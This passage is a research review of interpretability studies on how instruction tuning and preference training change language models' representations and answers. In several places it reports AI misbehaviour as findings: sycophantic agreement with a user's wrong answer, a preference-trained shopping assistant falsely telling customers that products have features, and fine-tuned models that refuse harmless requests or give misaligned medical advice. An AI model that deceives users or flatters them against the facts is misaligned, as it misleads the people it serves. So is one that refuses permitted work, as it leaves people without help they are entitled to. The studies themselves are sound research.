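*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports an experiment to separate the heads that register a user's opinion from those that retrieve an answer. The researchers used multiple-choice questions that the tuned Llama-3.1-8B model answered correctly until the prompt asserted a wrong answer. In a control version, they swapped the letters of two answers, which changed the correct letter without adding an opinion. Some heads in later layers mattered in both versions, so they probably retrieve the answer. Other heads, before layer 17, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Patching four of these heads in the tuned model reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

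The researchers then repeated the analysis on the base model:

| Heads in Llama-3.1-8B | Top ten in common | Correlation of effects | Slope, tuned against base | Mean effect of the top ten, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads (early) | 7 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.051 and 0.116 |
| Answer heads (late) | 9 | 0.96 | 1.01 | about 0.12 in both |

Post-training therefore didn't create either group. The doubling for opinion heads is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked the ten heads that were strongest in the tuned model. The slope, which uses all the early heads, suggests an increase of about a third. Luck in the selection is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since the answer heads showed no such growth. The chat template might explain some of it, because only the tuned model had one. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

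Gidi and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they measured how similar the agreement maps were across languages such as Spanish and Russian. Tuning didn't shift these similarities consistently in either direction. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the similarities had tended to increase during pretraining. Gidi and colleagues conclude that tuning doesn't substantially reorganise this structure.

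Their evidence is indirect because they compared heads across languages within each model, not between the base and tuned models. If tuning moved agreement from one head to another in every language, the similarity between languages would stay the same. They also ignored the sign of each score, so a head that switched from promoting the right form to suppressing it would look unchanged. The result makes a large reorganisation less likely, especially one that affects languages differently, but it doesn't show that the same heads handle agreement before and after tuning.

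### Repeated words

Ren and Wang's experiments on repeated words point to a larger change. In one experiment, models classified words as living or nonliving, and each word appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between appearances. Repetition made base models more confident in the right answer at every gap length, but in most tuned models this gain faded as the gap grew. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the prompt with dots, repetition still helped base models slightly, raising the log-odds of the right answer by 0.70 on average, but it lowered the log-odds by 2.36 in tuned models.

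To find the attention heads responsible, they ranked heads by how well attention to a word's earlier appearances predicted the gain from repetition, then switched off the top ten. The gain fell from 6.89 to 2.62 in the Llama 3 base model and from 5.52 to 1.84 in a Qwen2.5 base model, while switching off random heads made little difference. In the tuned versions, switching off the top ten barely changed the gain, which went from 2.05 to 1.97 in Llama 3 and from 2.31 to 2.14 in Qwen2.5.

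For base models, this is good causal evidence that looking back at earlier appearances produces most of the gain. Most tuned models also paid extra attention to earlier appearances, so Ren and Wang suggest that tuning changed what happens afterwards. But attention hardly predicted the gain in the tuned models, so the ten heads Ren and Wang switched off may have been the wrong ones. Patching activations between the two models would be a more direct test. The chat template is again a possible cause, since only the tuned models had it, and using three wordings of the task doesn't rule that out.

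### Emotions in six pairs of models

Jeong's 12 models form six pairs of base and tuned versions. In five pairs, the two versions' arrangements of emotions had a correlation of 0.918 to 0.985. In the smallest pair, Gemma-3 1B, the correlation was only 0.190, and the tuned version was closer to the other models than the base version was. Jeong proposes that post-training reorganises representations only if pretraining has left them immature.

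The evidence for this exception is weak. Jeong compared each model at the layer where it separated the emotions best, which was layer 9 in Gemma's base version and layer 15 in the tuned one. But the base version's calculations failed from about layer 12 onwards because of limited numerical precision, so the method could not have selected layer 15 for it. Its activations for unrelated sentences also pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.997. Jeong warns that rounding may have caused part of this and suggests repeating the measurement at higher precision. Until someone does, it is unclear whether tuning gave Gemma most of its emotion geometry or only made it measurable.

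The five high correlations should also be compared with those between different tuned models, which ranged from 0.742 to 0.919. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.918, almost the same as the correlation between the tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1. By this measure, post-training changed Llama 3.2 about as much as replacing it with a larger model from the same family would.

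### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Several studies from 2026 find that instruction tuning changes representations more than training on rewards does. Shi and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a teacher model's full solutions, while the other wrote its own and received a reward when the final answer was correct. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 26% to 68% for the imitating copy and to 77% for the rewarded one. On school science questions, accuracy fell from 79% to 52% for the imitating copy and rose to 90% for the rewarded one.

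As measured by the crosscoders, each copy shared most of its features with the base model. But the imitating copy had also gained many features that were almost exclusive to it and lost others from the base model. The rewarded copy had gained and lost few features. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-7B.

The difference could also come from the training text rather than the training objective. Both copies saw the same problems, but one trained on another model's writing and the other on its own. A model that imitates an unfamiliar style may need new features for that style, whatever the objective. Training a third copy to imitate correct solutions written by the base model could separate the two explanations. The penalty in the crosscoder could also exaggerate the difference if imitation weakened or strengthened many shared features without removing or creating any.

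Shi and colleagues also looked for the source of the rewarded copy's broader gains. They selected questions that this copy got right and the base model got wrong, and found 50 features that were more active in the rewarded copy on all five question sets. Switching these features off made the rewarded copy fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the set. Forcing them to a high value in the base model corrected 21% to 38% of its answers. The researchers conclude that the base model already had the necessary knowledge. This is plausible, but the base model had got every selected question wrong, so changing its answers could only raise its score. Guessing among four options would correct 25%, so the smaller gains are little evidence for that conclusion.

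Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to become more or less repetitive and more or less sycophantic. The average overlap with the base model's directions was 0.745 after instruction tuning and 0.939 after DPO. Applying DPO after instruction tuning didn't restore the directions, and the overlap was between 0.60 and 0.72. They describe instruction tuning as rewriting the geometry of a behaviour, and training on rewards as reweighting it. Their evidence about training on rewards comes from DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of responses rather than from rewards for new responses.

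DPO also changed the behaviour less. The table shows two behaviour scores for the sycophancy experiments:

| Training | Scores after training for more sycophancy | Scores after training for less |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.886 and 0.646 | 0.442 and 0.330 |
| DPO | 0.370 and 0.474 | 0.342 and 0.436 |

The two DPO models behaved almost alike, although their training had opposite aims. Because the training hardly changed the behaviour, the small change in its geometry is not surprising. A fairer comparison would match the models on behaviour first.

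### Two runs of the same training

Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives two different networks, so some of the difference between a base and a tuned model is chance. Chen and colleagues measured how much. They recorded which autoencoder features at layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B tended to be active together with which features at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the share of links that only one of them has:

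$$D = 1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}$$

They then repeated each kind of training several times. GRPO in the table is a common algorithm for reinforcement learning.

| Model and training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, instruction tuning | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
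| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

Only instruction tuning clearly moved the models further than the reruns differed from each other. DPO was borderline, and GRPO improved accuracy on its task, but its effect on the models was no larger than the difference between reruns. With $k$ reruns, the p-value can't be lower than $1/(k+1)$, however large the effect, because if training had no systematic effect, any of the $k + 1$ models, including the starting model, would be equally likely to be the odd one out. For four reruns, this limit is 0.2. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 instruction-tuned copies, which lowers the limit to 1/21, and all of them passed the test.

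Reinforcement learning with GRPO may still have changed the model, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, their test can't exclude a change common to all runs. All the runs started from the same model, and two runs were about as far from each other as from that model. If each had moved an equal distance in an unrelated direction, they would have been about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from each other as from the start. This suggests, though only weakly, that the runs had part of their change in common, since distances between sets of links don't follow this geometry exactly.

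The comparison also has limits as a test of training objectives. The learning rate for DPO was a tenth of that for instruction tuning, and the instruction data consisted of 900 examples of function calls (requests to outside software). Much of what instruction tuning removed concerned formatting, since 63% of the lost weight led to a single feature that responds to numbers, blank space and markup. A planned causal test also did not show that the new links reflect a new mechanism. Features that appeared only in the tuned model's graph affected its output more than random features did. But at two of three settings, their effect relative to that of features found only in the base model's graph was smaller in the tuned model than in the base model.

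Small differences in method can also change the results by as much as the effects being measured. Rebuilding the same graph on a different type of graphics processor changed it about as much as using a new random seed did. Chen and colleagues first reported that DPO's effect grew with training, but withdrew that claim after they rebuilt all the graphs on one type of processor.

### From stage to stage

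Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each training stage, which allows a comparison at full scale. By the same measure, instruction tuning moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.33, DPO moved it by a further 0.20, and reinforcement learning by a further 0.04 to 0.09. DPO had a substantial effect here, unlike in the small experiment. There is only one run per stage, so nobody knows how much reruns would differ. Two versions trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms were 0.10 apart, further than either had moved during reinforcement learning.

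In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked the ability to recall word pairs from a prompt across OLMo 2's training stages. They paired words in the prompt, such as "lock" with "balance" and "mutex" with "queue", added distracting text, and then asked the model for the partner of one word. They also trained a probe to read the partner from the model's activations at the end of the question.

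| OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) after | Wrong answers out of 400 | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 194 | 0.787 |
| Instruction tuning | 58 | 0.953 |
| DPO | 49 | about the same |
| Reinforcement learning | 48 | about the same |

Nearly all the improvement came with instruction tuning, but this stage came first, so it may have made improvements that later stages could also have made. The base model could already answer about half the questions, and its midtraining had included instructions. The probe also read the activations just before the answer, where the partner would become easier to decode if the model retrieved it more often. As Ravulapalli and Chadha say, the comparison can't show which stage formed the representation.

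### Longer training and stricter measures

Reinforcement learning can also shift representations if it runs for long enough. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested a version of Olmo 3 trained to program with GRPO for up to 2,400 steps, compared with 100 to 300 in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4% during training, while the accuracy of new probes trained at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. About half of the first probe's loss therefore came from changes that a new probe could adapt to, such as a shift in direction, rather than from the information becoming harder to decode. Jeong's comparison of cosines would miss a pure rotation, and a study that trained new probes at every stage would measure only the smaller decline.

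Model size doesn't explain the differences between studies in any simple way. Jeong found only one large change, in the smallest model. But in Ren and Wang's experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the gap between base and tuned models grew with size, and repetition made the right answer less likely in the largest tuned model. Tuning may therefore change how a larger model handles repeated words even if its emotion geometry is mature.

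The circuit studies mostly examined where a model performs a task, while the experiments on repetition tested how repetition affects the answer, so both sets of findings can be true of the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, tuning left the opinion heads largely where they were but made them stronger, which could be enough to turn a correct answer into a sycophantic one.

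## 2025 to 2026: what a model represents and what it answers

Tuning may change whether a model's answers agree with its representations, even if it leaves those representations largely intact. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated online shop. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to truth.

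In each scenario, a shopping assistant has product details that the customer can't see. The customer asks for a feature, such as a quick-start button on a microwave oven. In the details, the researchers either state that the cheapest product has the feature, state that it doesn't, or leave the question open. They tested two Llama models before and after preference training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model told the customer that the product had the feature.

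| The assistant's product details | Claimed the feature before training (%) | Claimed the feature after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269 between the product details and the assistant's claims. This could mean that the model had become confused about the products, so Liang and colleagues also measured its beliefs. They asked it directly, as a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature, and took the probability of "yes" as its belief. They then calculated a Bullshit Index,

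$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for 50 products and 0.1 for another 50. If it claims the feature for 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, $r$ is 0.8 and the index is 0.2. If training raises the second figure from 5 to 35, $r$ falls to 0.25 and the index rises to 0.75, although no belief has changed. In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become much more confused about the truth but was less committed to reporting it.

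That is plausible, because the relevant facts were in the prompt. But the "belief" was also an answer, to a different question, so the experiment compares two answers and doesn't measure the activations. The reward was also unusually likely to encourage false claims, since customers saw only the prices and couldn't check what the assistant told them.

### Bias and sensitivity

A weaker link between facts and claims can have two causes. The model may have become readier to say yes whatever the facts are, or worse at telling the cases apart. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. If $H$ is the rate of correct yes answers and $F$ the rate of false ones, sensitivity is

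$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Zero means that the judge can't tell the cases apart. The general readiness to say yes is a separate quantity, the response bias.

Liang and colleagues didn't report $d'$, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Comparing products that have the feature with those that lack it gives $1.15 + 1.19 \approx 2.3$ before training and $2.01 - 0.46 \approx 1.5$ after. If only the bias had changed, a correct-claim rate of 97.8% would have come with a false-claim rate of about 37%, not 68%. The change in bias and the drop in $d'$ therefore both seem to have contributed, though estimates based on rates this close to 100% are imprecise.

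In other cases, bias towards one answer may explain nearly all of the gap between what a model represents and what it answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that models often ranked valid items above invalid ones, but their threshold for "yes" was in the wrong place. Adding one constant to the scores raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 85% to 94% in one with 8 billion. A probe ranked the items only slightly better than the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" did. By this account, much of what earlier work called hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities.

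A constant can't help if the ranking itself is wrong. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam found several cases of this kind. He calculated sensitivity from the ranking,

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(A)$$

where $A$ is the AUROC, the chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one. An $A$ of 0.76 gives a $d'$ of 1, an $A$ of 0.5 gives 0, and an $A$ of 0.4 gives −0.36. Bias raises or lowers every score by the same amount, which leaves the order unchanged. A $d'$ clearly below zero therefore can't be mere bias and means that the model tends to rank the cases in reverse.

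### Recognising AI text

Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. He mainly asked them whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The question has little to do with truth conditions, but all the evidence is in the prompt, so a wrong answer can't be explained by a fact the model never learned. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The score for each text was the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human".

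Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the models mostly needed ordinary vocabulary and style to separate the texts. Yet many of the models' answers were near or below chance. After post-training, Qwen3 had a $d'$ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it gave an AI text the higher "AI" score in only about 24% of pairs.

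On identical prompts, the post-trained model was less sensitive than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change in sensitivity across the six families was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. With two other wordings of the prompt included, the overall mean was −0.29. Sensitivity declined with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons, so the average is more trustworthy than the result for any one model.

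Where developers had released intermediate versions, the decline mostly happened during instruction tuning. On the textbook summaries, Apertus, an open Swiss model, fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at this stage and then stayed near zero. OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and changed little afterwards. There were exceptions, such as the conversational version of OLMo 3, which declined on the chats only during preference training.

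A model may reverse the ranking because it misjudges which texts are AI-written, rather than because it recognises them and then says the opposite. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chats, the probes also ranked the texts in the wrong order. A model that always treats formal writing as a sign of AI could do well on one kind of text and badly on another. Correctly labelled examples in the prompt might correct such a rule, and 16 of them improved most models' answers. But the post-trained model remained less sensitive than its base model in all five comparisons.

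Post-training also changed how much the models adjusted their answers to the stated share of AI texts. If a prompt says that 80% of the texts come from an AI instead of 20%, an ideal judge should raise the log-odds of "AI" for every text by $\ln 4 - \ln \tfrac{1}{4} = 2.77$. The base models raised them by 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because their probabilities were generally more extreme.

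### Combining two models

To find where the decline came from, Laubrock used model stitching, which runs a prompt through the first layers of one model and the remaining layers of another. A base model and its tuned version can be stitched without conversion because both started from the same weights. The combined models still predicted ordinary text well. Both models have 32 layers. The table gives $d'$ on the textbook summaries.

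| Model | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Instruction-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| First layers from the base model, the rest tuned | 0.59 (8 layers) | −0.01 (16 layers) |
| First layers tuned, the rest from the base model | −0.50 (8 layers) | −0.48 (6 layers) |

The early layers determined the result. If tuning had changed only the last step before the answer, the upper layers would have determined it instead. This doesn't fit the idea that tuning only adjusts how the model words a finished judgment.

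The results from the combined models call for some caution because stitching can itself have an effect: both Apertus combinations gave results outside the range of the two original models. Stitching had almost no effect on a test of factual statements, which the two versions judged about equally well, but those judgments were far from chance and so harder to disturb. On the chats, eight tuned layers were not enough to reproduce the effect of tuning in either model, but sixteen reproduced most or all of it.

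### Patching the text and what follows it

Stitching replaces every position in the prompt at once, so Laubrock also patched activations between the two versions at selected positions. In the main prompt, the text came first, then the question, then a cue for the answer. At layer 16, giving the Apertus base model the tuned model's activations for the text left its $d'$ at 0.43, while giving it the tuned model's activations for everything after the text lowered its $d'$ to −0.42. In the other direction, giving the tuned model the base model's activations for everything after the text raised its $d'$ from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

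The difference between the models can come from weights in the early layers and still appear at late positions, because the words of the question also pass through the early layers, where attention carries information to them from the text. Changed weights can affect what information is carried even if either model could use the activations for the text itself. By layer 16, much of this transfer has already happened, so the difference is at the positions after the text.

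The two models differed in their lower layers. Patching the text's activations never transferred the change in OLMo 2, but in layers 2 to 12 of Apertus it moved the base model 22% to 46% of the way to the tuned one. So tuning had also changed how Apertus's early layers encoded the text.

A probe trained on the text's activations in one version of a model usually worked on the other, with an average loss of at most 0.15 in $d'$. Most probes for the newspaper segments and summaries were already at the maximum score, however, where a small change can't show. The chats are a better test, and the largest loss there was 0.16. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average loss in the upper layers was 0.7 to 1.9. Some models also had less decodable information there after post-training, so the damage was not always limited to how they used that information.

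Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, found a similar division when they varied the prompt instead of the weights. They used probes on five tasks, each with two possible answers. The information at the input tokens hardly changed with the instructions and was only weakly related to the model's behaviour. The information at the output tokens varied much more and was strongly related to behaviour. This supports the distinction between representation and readout, although it doesn't show what tuning does to either.

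### What passes through earlier tokens

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) tested how far the processing of earlier tokens explains a tuned model's behaviour. The key-value (KV) cache stores what the attention heads read from earlier tokens, and in a standard transformer it is the only way those tokens can influence later ones. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks, then had each original model answer using the cache of its fine-tuned version.

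Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly transferred this way, as did much of the misbehaviour learned from harmful training data. A Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none on its own, but gave them 4.8% of the time with the tuned model's cache. Much of the effect came from tokens that were the same in every training example, such as the system prompt and chat template, and especially from the last token before the answer.

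New skills mostly didn't transfer. These included extracting records from text, converting Hungarian spelling into sounds, and turning English requests into structured descriptions of what the user wants. For these skills, the changed weights had to be active while the model wrote the answer.

The agreement with *Represented but misread* is encouraging because the change again appeared in the positions that set up the answer, even though Laubrock's main prompts had no chat template. But all three of Loos and Eberle's models had already been instruction-tuned, so their results don't describe the step from a base model to an assistant. The habits also depended less on the cache when the researchers trained all the weights or used a higher learning rate.

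### Statements with "not"

Laubrock couldn't share the human writing used in the authorship tests, so he repeated the main analyses on public statements about cities, some of them negated. This second task also provides the most direct evidence about truth conditions. A sentence's negation is true exactly when the sentence is false, so a model that handles "not" correctly must reverse its judgment of the plain sentence, without needing any new facts.

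Bokaro is a city in India, so "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true and "The city of Bokaro is not in India" is false. Suppose a base model scores each statement by the log probability of "True" minus that of "False", and gives the first −4 and the second −3. Both scores are negative, so it answers "False" to both. Correcting for a constant bias toward "False" doesn't help, because the false statement has the higher score. Adding 3.5 to both scores, for example, gives −0.5 and 0.5, which makes both answers wrong. The model would produce this order if it judged whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the word "not".

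The Apertus base model showed this pattern across 748 pairs of negated statements. Its $d'$ was −0.88, where the highest possible value in the table is 4.54, so it gave the true statement the higher score only about 27% of the time.

| $d'$ on negated statements | Answers, base model | Answers after instruction tuning | Answers, final model | Probe, base model | Probe, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
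| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Post-training greatly improved the answers of four models. The Gemma figures are less certain because the base versions gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only 18% to 32%. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered well before post-training, and OLMo 3 became slightly worse after it. Laubrock suggests that their pretraining data contained instruction-like material, but that can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 2's midtraining data also included a large collection of instructions and the model still answered badly.

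Post-training made much less difference to scores on affirmative statements about various facts. OLMo 2's base model scored 1.79 on these, close to its probe's 2.15, and its final version scored 1.84. The number of facts the model knew apparently limited its score.

### Had the base models already combined the fact with "not"?

The perfect probe scores don't establish Laubrock's interpretation that every base model had combined the fact with the negation and that some didn't use the result. The probes were trained only on negated statements, which are true exactly when the city and the country don't belong together. A probe could therefore get every answer right by learning to label mismatched pairs as true, even if the model had ignored "not".

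Another of his tests suggests that this happened in at least two models. He trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked the negated statements in the wrong order, with a $d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43. After instruction tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly, with a $d'$ of 0.69 and 3.05. Du and colleagues' probe tests included no negated statements, so they could not have shown this change.

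So tuning may have helped the model combine the fact with "not", as well as connect an existing judgment to the words "True" and "False". Training a probe on plain and negated statements together in the base models would remove this shortcut and help test whether it did.

### Where the repair appears

Stitching together layers from the base and tuned models showed that the improvement in handling negation came mainly from layers 9 to 16 in OLMo 2 and Apertus. Both models still handled negation well when the first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the tuned one, but the improvement disappeared when the first 16 came from the base model.

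Laubrock then patched the tuned activations into the base model, one layer and one group of positions at a time. In OLMo 2, patching only the tokens of the statement at layer 12 raised $d'$ from 0.34 to 2.59, while the tuned model scored 3.09 on the same pairs. The share of the repair that this transferred is

$$\frac{2.59 - 0.34}{3.09 - 0.34} = 82\%$$

For each model, the table shows the largest value of this share and the layer by which the positions after the statement accounted for nearly all of the repair.

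| Model | Layers in model | Largest share carried by the statement | Repair nearly complete after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 82%, layer 12 | layer 16 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 32 | 23%, layer 14 | layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 19%, layer 11 | layer 20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 45%, layer 12 | layer 20 |

The upper layers of OLMo 2's base model could use the tuned model's representation of the statement almost as well as the tuned model's own upper layers could. They had lacked a suitable representation to use. The result hardly changed when the statement came before the question, so the tuned model was already encoding the negated statement differently before it reached the question. Here, instruction tuning improved the representation of a sentence's truth value, not only the readout.

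In Apertus, most of the change appeared after the statement, which fits a change in readout better. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement accounted for 90% of the repair at layer 16. Patching in the opposite direction suggests that the small share for Gemma 3 4B is misleading. Giving its tuned version the base model's activations for the statement at layer 11 lowered $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09. The tuned representation of the statement was therefore necessary but not sufficient in that model.

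By layer 16, each position after the statement already contains information it collected from the statement in lower layers. A patch at that layer therefore shows where the difference is, but not where the network computed it. This analysis also covers only four models, with at most 12 billion parameters and 100 test pairs each, which is too few models to say which pattern is typical.

### Changing the labels

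Post-training had made authorship judgments worse on average and judgments of negated statements mostly better. The instruction data may explain the difference. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. His search could have missed requests with unusual wording, and this correlation doesn't show which examples caused the improvement.

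He therefore tuned the OLMo 2 base model in five ways. He trained every version on the same 20,000 conversations. Three versions also trained on about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news articles, one with correct labels, one with random labels, and one with the more formal texts labeled as AI-written. A fourth also trained on classifying the same articles by topic, to check whether practice at making judgments was enough. The fifth trained only on the conversations. The table gives the average $d'$ over three runs.

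| Training added to the conversations | New news articles | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct authorship labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Labels based on formality | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic labels | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved judgments of news and textbook text but made judgments of the chats worse than chance. The formality labels helped on the summaries, where the AI texts were more formal than the human ones. They appeared to hurt on the newspaper segments, where the AI texts were less formal, but this effect was too uncertain to count as evidence.

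The model might have learned new features of AI writing from the labels, or learned to use features it already represented. To find out, Laubrock trained a probe on news articles in the untuned base model and applied it to the 300 chats. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and hardly at all with those of the models trained on random or topic labels. Most of the relationship remained after he accounted for the predictions of word-frequency classifiers. The training therefore seems to have tied the answer to something the base model already represented about news, which was misleading when the model applied it to chats.

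The probes for the text itself hardly changed during this training, but those at the last position became much less interchangeable with the base model's. Only the added examples differed between the versions, so this is the strongest evidence that a small set of labels can change the readout. The result doesn't explain the decline after the developers' own tuning. The version trained on conversations alone did not decline, perhaps because it used about 2% of the original data and trained only a small set of added weights. Nobody has yet identified which part of the full data made OLMo 2 worse at recognising AI text.
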